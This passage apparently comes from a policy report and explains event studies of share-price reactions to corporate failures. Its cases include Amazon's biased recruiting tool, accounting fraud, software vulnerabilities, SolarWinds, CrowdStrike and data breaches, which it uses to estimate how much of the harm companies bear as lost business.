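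The gap may widen as developers use their own models to do more of their research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the full automation of AI research as one of the challenges California will have to meet, along with making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. When a model is used only by its developer, no customers see it misbehave, so the developer's own staff are the first people who could report it.

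## Measuring what a company loses

When a company's failure becomes public, the losses come gradually. Customers leave when their contracts run out, engineers turn down job offers, and lenders charge more for the next loan. The company's accounts rarely show these losses separately. But investors try to foresee all of them as soon as they hear the news, because the value of a share depends on what the company will earn in future. If they expect a scandal to drive customers away, they will pay less for the shares. Economists estimate the loss from this reaction using an *event study*, which measures how far a company's share price moves around the date of some news, after allowing for what the rest of the market did.

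The earliest event study dates from 1933, according to *Event Studies*, a guide for researchers. The method spread after 1969, when Eugene Fama and colleagues used it to measure how quickly share prices adjust to news of a stock split. The method relies on the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that share prices quickly reflect all public information. If investors took months to react fully to a scandal, a few days of price movements would reveal little about its cost to the company.

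### From a share price to an abnormal return

The researcher first finds the earliest date investors could have learned the news, then sets an *event window* around it, usually one to ten trading days long. A wider window catches investors who heard early or reacted late, but it also lets in more unrelated news.

Next, the researcher works out how the share normally behaves. This takes an earlier stretch of trading, typically 90 to 250 days, that stops some days or weeks before the event so that early rumours do not distort it. Over this period the researcher fits a line known as the market model:

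R_it = α_i + β_i × R_mt + ε_it

R_it is the return on company i's shares on day t, the percentage change in their price including any dividend. R_mt is the return on the whole market, which researchers often measure with an index such as the S&P 500, which follows about 500 large US companies. β (beta) is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall by 1.5% when the market falls by 1%. α is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and ε is the rest of the share's return that day.

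The *abnormal return* on a day in the event window is the gap between the actual return and the one the line predicts:

AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i × R_mt)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the *cumulative abnormal return*, or CAR:

CAR_i = Σ AR_it

Some researchers skip the fitted line and subtract the market's return from the company's, which amounts to assuming that α is 0 and β is 1.

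Share prices move every day for no obvious reason, so the last step is to ask whether the CAR is larger than chance would produce. With N companies, the usual test divides their average CAR by its standard error:

t = average CAR / (s / √N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the CARs, which measures how much they vary between companies. If the news had no effect, a t above 2 or below -2 would occur only about one time in twenty. With a single company there is nothing to average, so the researcher has to compare its CAR with the ordinary day-to-day variation in its share price.

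### Amazon and the recruiting tool

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built a recruiting tool, found it biased against women and scrapped it. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) dates the story to 9 October and presumes that Reuters had a source inside the company. Amazon's shares closed at $93.52 that day and at $85.97 two days later, adjusted for a later share split. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis on bias in hiring software, writes that this fall of about 8% "appears to closely correlate" with the news. Amazon had briefly been worth $1 trillion the month before, so 8% was roughly $70bn.

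But almost every large company lost value on those days. On 10 October the S&P 500 fell 3.3% and Amazon 6.2%, according to MPR News' *Dow industrials sink 831 points as tech companies plunge* (2018). *Black Wednesday?* (Wieczner, 2018) reported that only 17 stocks in the index rose. *Tech Stocks From Apple to Amazon Got Crushed Today. Here’s Why* (Pressman, 2018) attributed the sell-off to rising interest rates and noted that Apple had lost 4% and Alphabet 5%. The index fell another 2.1% the next day, which GBH's *U.S. Stocks Slump on Day of Wide Swings* (2018) linked to interest rates, signs of a global slowdown and the US-China trade dispute.

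We need Amazon's beta to work out how much of its return is left for the recruiting tool to explain. The investment-research firm Morningstar (2020) put it at 1.34 over the five years to May 2020. A proper event study would use only data from before the news, but this figure is close enough for an illustration. Over two days, α is small enough to ignore. The figures are rounded, so some sums differ in the last digit.

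| | 10 October | 11 October | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −3.29% | −2.06% | −5.34% |
| Amazon's expected return (1.34 × the market) | −4.40% | −2.76% | −7.16% |
| Amazon's actual return | −6.15% | −2.04% | −8.20% |
| Abnormal return | −1.75% | +0.71% | −1.04% |

The market and Amazon's usual sensitivity to it account for about seven of the eight percentage points. The remaining point depends heavily on the choice of beta. Hedgeye's *The Perils of FAANG Stock Outperformance* (2018) put the six-month betas of Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google between 1.1 and 1.8 that year. Amazon's CAR would be −2.3% with a beta of 1.1 and +1.4% with a beta of 1.8, which would mean the stock did better than expected while Amazon's tool was in the news.

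MSCI's *Did FAANG Stocks lead the US Stock Market Drop?* uses a more detailed model, which also accounts for the tendency of companies in the same industry, or shares that have recently done well, to fall together. Based on these common factors, the model predicted that Amazon would fall 6.55% on 10 October. It fell 6.15%, so the part of its return specific to the company was slightly positive. The next day provides slight evidence of a loss specific to Amazon, which fell 2% while the five technology stocks as a group fell only 0.65%.

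Even so, nobody could tell such a difference from noise. Suppose Amazon's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day. Over two days that grows to 2.1% (it rises with the square root of the number of days), so a CAR of −1% is well within the normal range. The share price therefore provides no evidence that the story hurt Amazon, but a company of that size could have lost several billion dollars without anyone detecting it.

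### Where event studies go wrong

Amazon's case illustrates the most common problem, which is other news on the same day. Studying many companies helps because unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out, but not when companies release bad news in batches. If firms often admit to a security failure in the same announcement as poor sales, the average CAR will include the effect of both and overstate the loss from the failure.

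Leaks have the opposite effect. If investors already thought it 60% likely that a company had misled its customers, the price fell by 60% of the eventual loss before the announcement, and the event window captures only the remaining 40%. Researchers search news archives for early rumours and may start the window sooner, but they cannot see what people learned privately. The exact hour can matter too. If the Reuters story came out while the stock market was open on 9 October, that day's closing price, which the calculation above uses as its starting point, would already include some of the reaction in Amazon's share price.

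Many kinds of failure are also too rare for a precise estimate. With the same daily noise of 1.5%, a three-day CAR has a standard deviation of about 2.6%. A study of 25 failures would then have a standard error of about 0.5%, and a true average loss of 1% would fall just short of statistical significance. With 100 failures, the same loss would be clearly significant. A small study that finds "no significant effect" therefore doesn't rule out losses large enough to matter to a company.

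Two other faults make researchers too confident. First, bad news tends to make a share more volatile as investors argue over what it means. A researcher who judges the reaction by the share's volatility in calmer times will mistake some of the extra noise for an effect. Second, companies in one industry often suffer similar failures in the same weeks, and their shares move together, so fifty events may contain much less information than fifty independent ones. If each pair of CARs has a correlation of only 0.05, the true standard error for fifty events is almost twice what the usual formula gives, and a t of 3 falls to 1.6. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, found that the average loss after cyber incidents was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for both problems.

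Finally, a fall may be temporary. Narayanan also looked at the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, whose shares fell 11% in the two weeks before a BBC documentary about its use of algorithms to make staff redundant. The shares then recovered more than a third of that loss in a single day. (The thesis did not adjust these prices for the market either, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine, which may explain some of the movement.) A study with a short window would count such a dip as a lasting loss. A window of a year would show whether the price recovered, but daily noise of 1.5% adds up to about 24% over a year, which is enough to hide the effect of almost any scandal.

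### Separating reputation from fines

A fall in the share price combines everything investors expect the failure to cost. To isolate the reputational penalty, researchers convert the fall into money and take away the costs they can observe:

reputational penalty = total loss in value − legal penalty − cost of repair

The conversion matters because debt magnifies the percentage fall in a company's share price. If a business is worth $100m and owes $50m, its shares are worth $50m, and a failure that destroys $10m of the business will cut the share price by 20%. Without the debt, the share price would fall by only 10%.

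*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) is the best-known application. It covers all 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which the SEC or the Department of Justice took action over misstated accounts. Each case produced news on several dates, such as the first sign of trouble, the announcement of an investigation, the charges and the settlement. Karpoff, Lee and Martin subtracted the market's return from the company's on each of these days and added up the results. On the day of the first sign of trouble alone, the average company lost a quarter of its value. Platinum Software lost 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to correct its accounts.

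Accounting fraud requires one more subtraction. False accounts lead investors to overpay for the shares, so the price would fall once the truth came out even if nobody thought worse of the management. Suppose a company has $100m of assets and investors value it at 1.5 times its reported assets. If it falsely reports $110m, its value rises from $150m to $165m, and it will lose the extra $15m when the truth comes out. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this loss by multiplying each company's largest write-off during the case by the usual ratio of market value to assets in its industry.

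The 384 companies with enough data lost $152.5bn in total. Fines accounted for $5.0bn, settlements with shareholders for $8.6bn and the correction of false accounts for $37.4bn. The remaining $101.5bn, two-thirds of the total, is the estimated reputational penalty, which is about 7.5 times the legal penalty (fines and settlements combined). For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents to legal penalties and $2.71 to reputational damage.

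The $101.5bn also includes anything the researchers failed to measure. By their definition, it includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which are not reputational losses in the sense of trading partners expecting less. More seriously, companies often falsify their accounts because business is bad, and investors who discover the fraud may discover the bad business too. Karpoff and colleagues tried to avoid overstating the reputational loss, for instance by including in the correction write-offs that probably had nothing to do with the fraud. They also repeated the calculation for the 194 companies that survived, and the reputational share rose to 73%. Even if they had underestimated the correction by half, the reputational penalty would be about $64bn, still 4.7 times the legal one.

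A few huge cases dominate these totals. The average company lost $397m, but the median company lost only $21m and paid no fine or settlement. The sample also leans towards serious cases, because the researchers worked backwards from enforcement actions to find the first sign of trouble. It leaves out suspicious announcements that led to no enforcement action, which probably did less damage.

Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depend more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's argument predicts.

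### Who was harmed

Accounting fraud harms the investors and lenders whose money the company needs, while dangerous products usually harm customers. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman published *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, an event study of drug and car recalls in the United States. They found that the fall in share prices cost the makers' shareholders far more than the direct expense of the recalls, such as destroying the drugs or repairing the cars.

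Their result for cars has not held up well. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems in the data and found little evidence that the recalls significantly hurt shareholders. A recall is also an awkward test of reputation, because it reveals a defect but also shows that the maker is fixing it. And if investors expect injured customers to sue, the expected cost of the lawsuits will look like lost reputation unless the researcher subtracts it.

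Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examines listed companies that broke US environmental law in the 1980s and 1990s. Their shares fell significantly when the news came out, but by an amount similar to the legal penalties, and companies facing larger penalties lost more. The average fall was 0.62% of the company's value. Fines, damages and legally required clean-up averaged 2.26%, so investors had probably expected some of the cost already. After excluding cases that became public only at settlement, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero.

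Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the original data and confirmed its result. In newer cases, they found that share prices fell less, although the average legal penalty had risen, and they again found no significant reputational penalty.

These results fit the theory that only people who deal with a company can punish it by withdrawing. But accounting fraud and pollution differ in other ways. Fraud usually involves senior managers and casts doubt on every figure the company has published, while a chemical leak may result from a mistake at one plant and reveal nothing about the products. Polluters also face large clean-up bills, so less of their loss can be attributed to reputation.

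A fairer test compares both kinds of victim within one industry and under one regulator. Armour, Mayer and Polo did this for British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), the study behind the call for heavier fines when firms wrong third parties. They examined a few dozen penalties imposed by the London Stock Exchange and the Financial Services Authority, then the main financial regulator. These bodies normally announced nothing until they had settled on a penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time. This made leaks less of a problem and gave each case a single clear date.

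The reputational penalty was almost nine times the fine on average, but it appeared only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, the share price did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. This result could not prove much alone, because dividing a few dozen cases by type of victim leaves very few in each group. Together with the two environmental studies, it makes a good case that markets punish harm to trading partners more heavily than harm to third parties. The size of the difference is far less certain, because the ratios come from different countries, decades and kinds of wrongdoing.

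The boundary is also less sharp than the theory suggests. Some customers will leave a company that harms strangers, and some engineers will refuse to work for it. The women Amazon's tool marked down were job applicants with little business to withdraw, but Amazon's female employees had reason to care about the story.

### From a share price to λ

Most event studies do not measure a company's reputational loss relative to the harm it caused, which is what matters for its caution. A reputational loss of nine times the fine can still be small relative to the harm if the fine is small. Suppose that a firm does $100m of harm, pays a fine of $1m and loses $9m of business because of damage to its reputation. The ratio of reputational loss to fine is nine, but λ, the share of the harm that comes back as lost business, is only 0.09. If the regulator raised the fine to $9m, the ratio would drop to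 one and λ would not change.

Accounting fraud comes closest. If the harm is the amount by which the fraud inflated the company's value, a reputational loss of $2.71 per dollar of inflated value would mean a λ of 2.7, easily enough to deter a fraud that was certain to come out. This measure of harm is crude, since only people who bought at the inflated price lost money, and those who sold to them gained. Accounting fraud also directly damages investors' trust, and there is no reason to expect a similar reputational loss when an AI system harms strangers.

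Measuring λ is even harder for AI failures at very large companies. If Amazon is worth $900bn and its abnormal returns vary by 1.5% a day, ordinary noise moves its value by about $13bn a day. If a failure did $1bn of harm and cost Amazon $1bn in lost business, λ would equal 1, but an event study would not detect the loss. The same loss at a company worth $5bn would cut its share price by 20%. Event studies can therefore detect a reputational penalty much more easily at small, specialised companies than at the conglomerates that develop some of the most capable models.

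Investors can also misjudge the damage. *Event Studies* cites 2026 research on corporate takeovers, in which the share-price reaction to the announcement was unrelated to the value the deal later created. The reaction mostly reflected news about the buyer's existing business. A scandal may likewise change investors' view of a company for reasons unrelated to its customers, such as a greater chance of new regulation. The method also can't be used for companies without listed shares.

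An event study measures what companies lose when they are caught, but deterrence also depends on how likely they are to be caught. Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimated that likelihood for accounting fraud. The number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of companies that corrected their accounts, or 80% if half of those corrections were innocent. But companies that correct their accounts have already admitted that something was wrong, and nobody knows how many other companies had something wrong and never admitted it. The researchers therefore declined to say whether legal penalties should be higher or lower.

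## Software vulnerabilities: what vendors lose

Event studies can draw on far more failures in software than in AI. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as hand over private files. By March 2026 the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities had more than 320,000 entries, nearly 48,000 of them added in 2025.

Software companies also operate much like AI developers. They release products early and fix them later with updates called patches. Their licences limit their liability, and their customers find it expensive to leave. Telang and Wattal note that vendors, customers and American courts all consider software so complex that it will probably have defects.

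If investors expect flaws, the share price already allows for them, and one more should barely move it. A long list of flaws may even be a sign of success, because popular products attract more attackers and researchers. ITPro's *A robust cyber security industry requires software vendors to pull their weight* points out that when every program constantly needs updates, buyers struggle to tell which ones are well built. A vendor that spends more on security may then get little credit for it.

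### The fall on the day

Telang and Wattal tested whether investors react to announcements of software vulnerabilities. They collected 146 announcements about 18 listed vendors, made between January 1999 and May 2004, from newspapers, newswires, the technology site news.com and CERT, a clearing house for security warnings. They excluded announcements that coincided with other news, such as a merger, and those about flaws in shared technical standards, for which no single vendor was responsible. They measured the abnormal return on the day of the announcement, using the NASDAQ index as the market benchmark.

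The average vendor lost 0.63% of its value on the day of the announcement, a fall that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. Abnormal returns were negative after 64% of the announcements. The average fall was still 0.53% after removing the most extreme tenth of cases at each end, so a few very large losses do not explain the result.

Over longer periods the evidence is much weaker. The average loss was 0.47% after three trading days, 0.25% after six and 0.8% after eleven, and chance could easily account for any of these. The shares may have recovered within days, or the loss may have lasted but been too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

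The average loss in market value on the day was $0.86bn, but this figure is more doubtful than the percentage fall. Microsoft made 46% of the announcements, and its average fall of 0.28% was indistinguishable from zero, but because the company was so large, that fall came to $0.92bn per flaw. Code Red, one of the most destructive computer worms of the period, did an estimated $2.1bn of damage in total, and most flaws do far less. If an ordinary flaw really cost its vendor $0.86bn, λ would usually be well above 1. Investors may have taken each flaw as a sign of more to come, but much of the average loss is probably noise in the share prices of a few very large companies.

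### What the market rewards

Telang and Wattal then estimated how the loss varied with the type of flaw, holding other features of the announcement constant.

| Feature of the announcement | Effect on the vendor's abnormal return | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A patch was ready | 0.83 points better | 4% |
| The flaw could disrupt a service but not expose data | 0.76 points better | 6% |
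| The flaw was severe | 0.6 points worse | 10% |
| An outsider found the flaw | 0.5 points worse | 16% |
| Code to exploit the flaw was already public | 0.5 points worse | 24% |

Having a patch ready made the clearest difference. Vendors with a patch lost 0.37% on average, and those without one lost 1.49%. Telang and Wattal give two conflicting figures for how many flaws had a patch, 24% in a table and almost 76% in their discussion. Only the higher figure is consistent with an overall loss of 0.63%. At that rate, about 35 unpatched flaws account for more than half of the total percentage loss, a small sample for such an influential result.

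A vendor that expects to lose more if a flaw is disclosed unpatched has good reason to repair flaws quickly and to ask anyone who finds one to keep quiet until the patch is ready. CERT typically gave vendors 45 days before disclosing a flaw. But a quick patch reduces what the vendor stands to lose, which weakens its incentive to prevent flaws. Telang and Wattal cite an estimate that repairing a flaw costs $2,000–9,000 during testing and at least four to eight times as much after release. Even $72,000, eight times the upper figure, is trivial compared with what a large vendor could lose by launching a month late.

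The results for severity and confidentiality suggest that vendors should test hardest where a flaw would expose data or do the most damage. Flaws that the announcements described as "serious" or "dangerous" cost vendors 0.76%, and the others cost them almost nothing. But Telang and Wattal judged severity from those words, so investors may have reacted to the alarming language as much as to the danger.

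Vendors apparently gained nothing by finding their own flaws. In the simple averages, they lost 0.95% when they found the flaw themselves and 0.47% when an outsider did. The order reversed once the researchers accounted for patches and other features, but neither difference was statistically significant. Telang and Wattal conclude that a vendor may be better off hiding its repairs in a larger update and announcing a flaw only if someone else already has.

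Vendors now have many more flaws that they can choose to disclose or keep quiet about. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that automated tools can find exploitable flaws without scarce experts, so the difficulty now lies in what happens after a flaw is recorded. According to Sistany, disclosure rules for vendors take effect only when a third party has observed an attack. Until then, a vendor can decide whether to tell customers about a flaw it knows about but has not fixed.

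### Beyond the newspapers

Journalists choose to cover the more alarming flaws, so a sample based on their reports will tend to overstate the usual loss. In Telang and Wattal's data, vendors lost 0.98% when the popular press broke the news and 0.47% when CERT or news.com did.

Anwar, Khormali and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, avoided this problem by using the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They matched 101,580 flaws reported up to May 2018 to 202 listed vendors and searched the linked web pages for the earliest date each flaw was public. They then used a neural network to predict what each vendor's share price would have been without the news. For 155 of the 202 vendors, the actual price was below the prediction on at least one of the three days from disclosure.

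This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if flaws had no effect, about half of the vendors would fall short of the prediction on any one day, and if the three days were independent, 88% would do so at least once. The actual share was 77%. The network was also trained only on each company's own past prices. It made no allowance for how the rest of the market moved on the day, though market moves explained most of Amazon's fall in October 2018. Anwar and colleagues call their results significant because each estimate lies within its own confidence interval, but that is true of any estimate. A result is significant if the interval excludes zero. The interval for Microsoft, which had the most flaws of any vendor (5,540), runs from slightly below zero to slightly above.

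The results fit the idea that a flaw in one of a large vendor's many products hardly affects the vendor. Vendors with few recorded flaws, mostly smaller companies, seemed to suffer more. The link between a flaw's severity and the vendor's loss was very weak.

Ottonello and Rizzo's *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (2024) gives a better estimate of the typical loss. They compared vendors affected by vulnerabilities on two public lists with other software companies. One list is a government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Between 2006 and 2023, vendors lost 0.22–0.27% over the three days around an announcement, less than half of Telang and Wattal's figure. They found no significant further loss over the following quarter.

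The samples differ too much to prove that investors have become more tolerant, though Telang and Wattal found hints of it. In their data, the loss per flaw was two percentage points larger in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in 2003–04, when it was smallest. They suggest that announcements may have become commonplace.

### Who pays for a flaw

Ottonello and Rizzo mainly study the companies that use the software. They traced the listed customers of 66 vendors and assembled a record of 785 cyberattacks on listed companies. After a flaw became public, the vendor's customers suffered more attacks in the next quarter. The increase came from attacks that exploited software flaws. Other attacks, such as those using stolen passwords, did not increase significantly, and minor flaws had no effect. This pattern makes it less likely that the link between flaws and attacks arises simply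 because careless customers choose careless vendors. Customers also invested less, and their sales grew more slowly.

The customers' shares did not react in the three days around the announcement, but over the next quarter they lost 0.6–0.8% relative to the researchers' model predictions. When attackers used a flaw to break into a customer, its shares fell 1.1–1.3% within three days. Ottonello and Rizzo think investors quickly blame the vendor named in the news but take months to work out which other companies run its software.

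By a rough calculation, customers' shareholders lose far more than the vendor's. The researchers could link each vendor to an average of 58 listed customers. Suppose the vendor is worth $10bn and each customer $1bn. A 0.25% fall in the vendor's value then costs its shareholders $25m, while a 0.7% fall in the customers' value costs their shareholders $406m in total. Even if none of the vendor's $25m loss came from the expense of repairs, λ would be only about 0.06. Including unlisted customers and people whose data the attackers stole would make it smaller still.

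The estimate of customers' losses is uncertain, since many things can move a share price in three months. Ottonello and Rizzo also counted every customer of a vendor as exposed to a flaw in any of its products, although a company that buys a vendor's database may not use its web browser. Even if customers lost only a quarter of the estimated amount, the vendor's loss would be only about a quarter of theirs.

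The harm was greater when the vendor had a larger share of the market. A flaw in a popular product is worth more effort to exploit because an attacker can use it against thousands of companies. Popularity also makes the product harder to abandon, so the vendors whose flaws do the most damage may be among those customers can least easily punish.

### SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike

Averages over hundreds of flaws may hide what happens after a real disaster, and three of the best-known ended very differently.

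In December 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the code, and the hackers used it to break into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. SolarWinds' shares fell by about 25% in two days and 35% by the end of the month, according to a later complaint by the SEC. A year after the disclosure, its shareholders were still down by roughly 40%, even counting the value of a division the company had since spun off.

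The loss of customers was much smaller. They renewed 88% of their maintenance contracts in 2021, a few percentage points less than before, and revenue from the remaining business was roughly flat. The legal penalty was also small. SolarWinds paid $26m to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in 2023 for misleading investors, but a judge dismissed most of the case the next year and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025. The 35% fall in the company's value, from about $7bn, erased roughly $2.5bn, nearly a hundred times the settlement. Part of that reflected the cost of repairs and of lawsuits, which investors expected to go worse than they did, but the whole fall is hard to explain without some loss of trust.

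Investors barely reacted to Microsoft's security failure in 2023. Hackers linked to China obtained one of the company's digital signing keys and used it to read email in Exchange Online, its hosted email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and more than 500 other people. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

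The board had no power to fine anyone. Microsoft's shares rose by more than a third in the year after it disclosed the intrusion, while the market rose by about a quarter, and its revenue grew by 16% in the financial year to June 2024. In the year after the board's report, the shares fell about 9% while the market rose by about as much. Investors were thinking mostly about AI and cloud computing in both periods, so the share price is weak evidence of the intrusion's effect. As with Amazon, a loss of several billion dollars might not have been visible in it. Nothing suggests that customers left in large numbers. Federal agencies, whose email the hackers had read, ran much of their daily work on Microsoft's products and could not replace them quickly.

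On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike had 29,000 customers, many of them large businesses, according to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*. Its shares fell 11% that day and 13% on the next trading day, erasing about $19bn in market value. Telang and Wattal's finding that investors care less about disruption than about stolen data clearly does not hold in every case.

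The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn. The two-day fall in CrowdStrike's shares therefore implies a λ of about 3.5, though the true figure would be lower because the estimate omits smaller companies and victims abroad. But a year later the shares stood about a third higher than before the outage. CrowdStrike also reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, whom it had retained partly by giving them extra products and time. If such concessions cost it $50m a quarter for a year, they would amount to less than 4% of the $5.4bn. An event study would have recorded a very large penalty, even though the loss of business was probably a small fraction of the harm.

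That fits the pattern net.wars describes, in which a company's share price drops after a failure and often seems to have recovered a year later, while its customers deal with the consequences. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500m. When Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped liability in the single-digit millions. A judge in Georgia let most of Delta's claims go ahead in May 2025, partly because such a cap may not protect a company that was grossly negligent.

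### Why customers stay

A customer that has lost faith in its vendor still has to compare the cost of staying with the cost of leaving. Suppose that after a failure it expects to lose an extra $1m a year by staying, and that replacing the software would cost $5m. Over a three-year contract, the customer saves $2m by staying. It would also stay if the vendor were slightly worse. The vendor loses the account only if the customer's expected loss over the contract exceeds $5m, and then it loses the whole account. Lock-in therefore weakens the incentive to prevent ordinary failures much more than the incentive to prevent the worst ones.

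Even locked-in customers can refuse to buy anything more, or demand a discount, as CrowdStrike's did. New customers can choose another vendor, which matters most to a vendor that depends on rapid growth. A company that buys access to an AI model may also find it easier to switch than one that has installed security software on every computer, especially if it already uses models from several developers.

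Quick repair also protects vendors. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in under 80 minutes. Customers needed days to restart many of their machines by hand, but they could see what had gone wrong and that it was over. SolarWinds could offer a clean version of its software, but customers could not tell from it what the spies had already taken. This difference may help explain why CrowdStrike's share price recovered and SolarWinds's did not, though SolarWinds was also growing more slowly.

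Once a vendor has released a patch, it can also blame customers who haven't installed it, even though the flaw still puts them at risk. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, but many companies had not installed the patch. Ottonello and Rizzo cite an industry report in which only 10% of organisations had fixed all their known flaws within a year of first checking for them. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is less able to blame customers, because it can update the model for everyone at once. But its repairs are less certain, because retraining a model to stop a dangerous behaviour may only make that behaviour rarer, whereas software engineers can usually remove a flaw by rewriting a few lines of code.

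## Data breaches and privacy scandals

In a *data breach*, outsiders steal personal data that a company failed to protect, so the company is also a victim. In a *privacy scandal*, the company itself uses or shares data in ways people had not agreed to. A breach usually resembles a skipped safety test, because the company saved money by omitting a precaution and might never have suffered for it. A scandal is closer to the cheating in Klein and Leffler's model, because the company often profited from the conduct and can't stop without giving up income.

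### Two studies of the same decade

Dewan and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, collected 776 news reports of cyberattacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The companies' shares had an average abnormal return of −0.15% on the day of the report and −0.30% over the three days around it. If the reports had no effect, falls this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Over eleven days, the average was −0.39%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dewan and Ali estimated the average loss at $309m on the day and $619m over three days.

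Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, covered the same years and found a larger fall, but could not rule out chance. From 106,248 headlines, they identified 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. In the 126 incidents on which they could run all their tests, shares lost an average of 0.84% over three days. An ordinary test gave a t-statistic of −2.58, and chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about one time in a hundred. After they corrected for the extra volatility that follows bad news and for shares that move together, the t-statistic was −1.23, and the probability rose to more than one in five.

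The two teams therefore disagree less about the size of the loss than about how certain it is. After the correction, Maréchal and colleagues' data are compatible with anything from an average loss of about 2% to a small gain. Dewan and Ali describe no such correction. If it halved their t-statistic, as it did for Maréchal and colleagues, their three-day result would not be significant either.

Much of the difference in size probably comes from which events each team counted. Three quarters of Dewan and Ali's reports were about companies that had been in the news for an attack before, and those companies' shares fell by only 0.14%. Shares of first-time victims fell by 0.79%, almost the same as in the other study. Maréchal and colleagues kept only the first headline about an incident and usually required two months between incidents at the same company, so more of their events were new information.

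The $309m figure is much less reliable than the percentages. Dewan and Ali multiplied the average fall, 0.15%, by the average company's market value, $206bn. This overstates the average loss if larger companies lose a smaller percentage, as their own results suggest. When widely read outlets reported an attack, smaller companies lost 0.79% over three days and larger ones 0.06%. Suppose one company is worth $400bn and loses nothing, while another is worth $12bn and loses 0.3%. Multiplying their average fall, 0.15%, by their average value, $206bn, gives $309m, but their actual average loss is $18m.

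### Which attacks cost shareholders most

In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that shareholders lose most when attackers take personal financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers. In their event study of 165 attacks between 2005 and 2017, shares in companies that lost such information fell by 1.09% over three days. Shares in the other companies fell by 0.23%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at first, but it grew to 1.8 percentage points and became significant after controlling for company size, age, debt and other features.

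Maréchal and colleagues also tested eleven types of incident. Data breaches stood out, with a loss of 1.2–1.3%, while ransomware, which locks up a company's files until it pays, had no clear effect. If none of the types mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The data breach result is more believable because Kamiya and colleagues found something similar with different data.

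A few companies suffer most of the damage. In Maréchal and colleagues' sample, a data breach cost shareholders $1.9bn on average, but the median loss was $105m. Direct costs are skewed too. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Sasha Romanosky on more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the average cost was $6m and the median was $170,000. That median is about what a typical firm spent on computer security in a year.

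Some of the largest estimates depend on which attacks the researchers selected. Kamiya and colleagues calculated that 75 attacks destroyed $104bn of market value, and that known expenses such as repairs and legal penalties explained about 1% of the loss. Attributing the rest to reputation would probably overstate the penalty, because they included only attacks after which the company's shares did worse than expected. The total therefore includes falls that happened by chance and leaves out gains. They also had cost figures for just 21 of the 75 attacks and counted the costs of the other 54 as zero.

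Their evidence on sales is a better sign that some customers leave. They compared companies that had lost financial information with similar companies that had not been attacked, over the three years before and after the attack. Sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, mostly at large companies and retailers, though this result was only weakly significant. Credit ratings dropped by about a third of a notch, so some companies probably had to borrow on worse terms.

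### Attacks that companies withheld

Most of these studies rely heavily on attacks that companies announced. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) separated attacks that companies disclosed from attacks that companies knew about but outsiders revealed first. The outsiders included customers whose data had been stolen and sometimes the hackers.

| | Fall in market value after three days | Fall after a month |
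|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Company withheld it and outsiders revealed it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The gap could mean that companies hide their worst attacks or that investors punish them for hiding attacks. Amir and colleagues favour the first explanation. The withheld attacks were more severe by both the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Companies that stayed silent also tended to have weaker governance and fewer analysts following them. Amir and colleagues estimated from the difference in market reactions that managers disclose an attack once investors see at least a 40% chance that one has happened.

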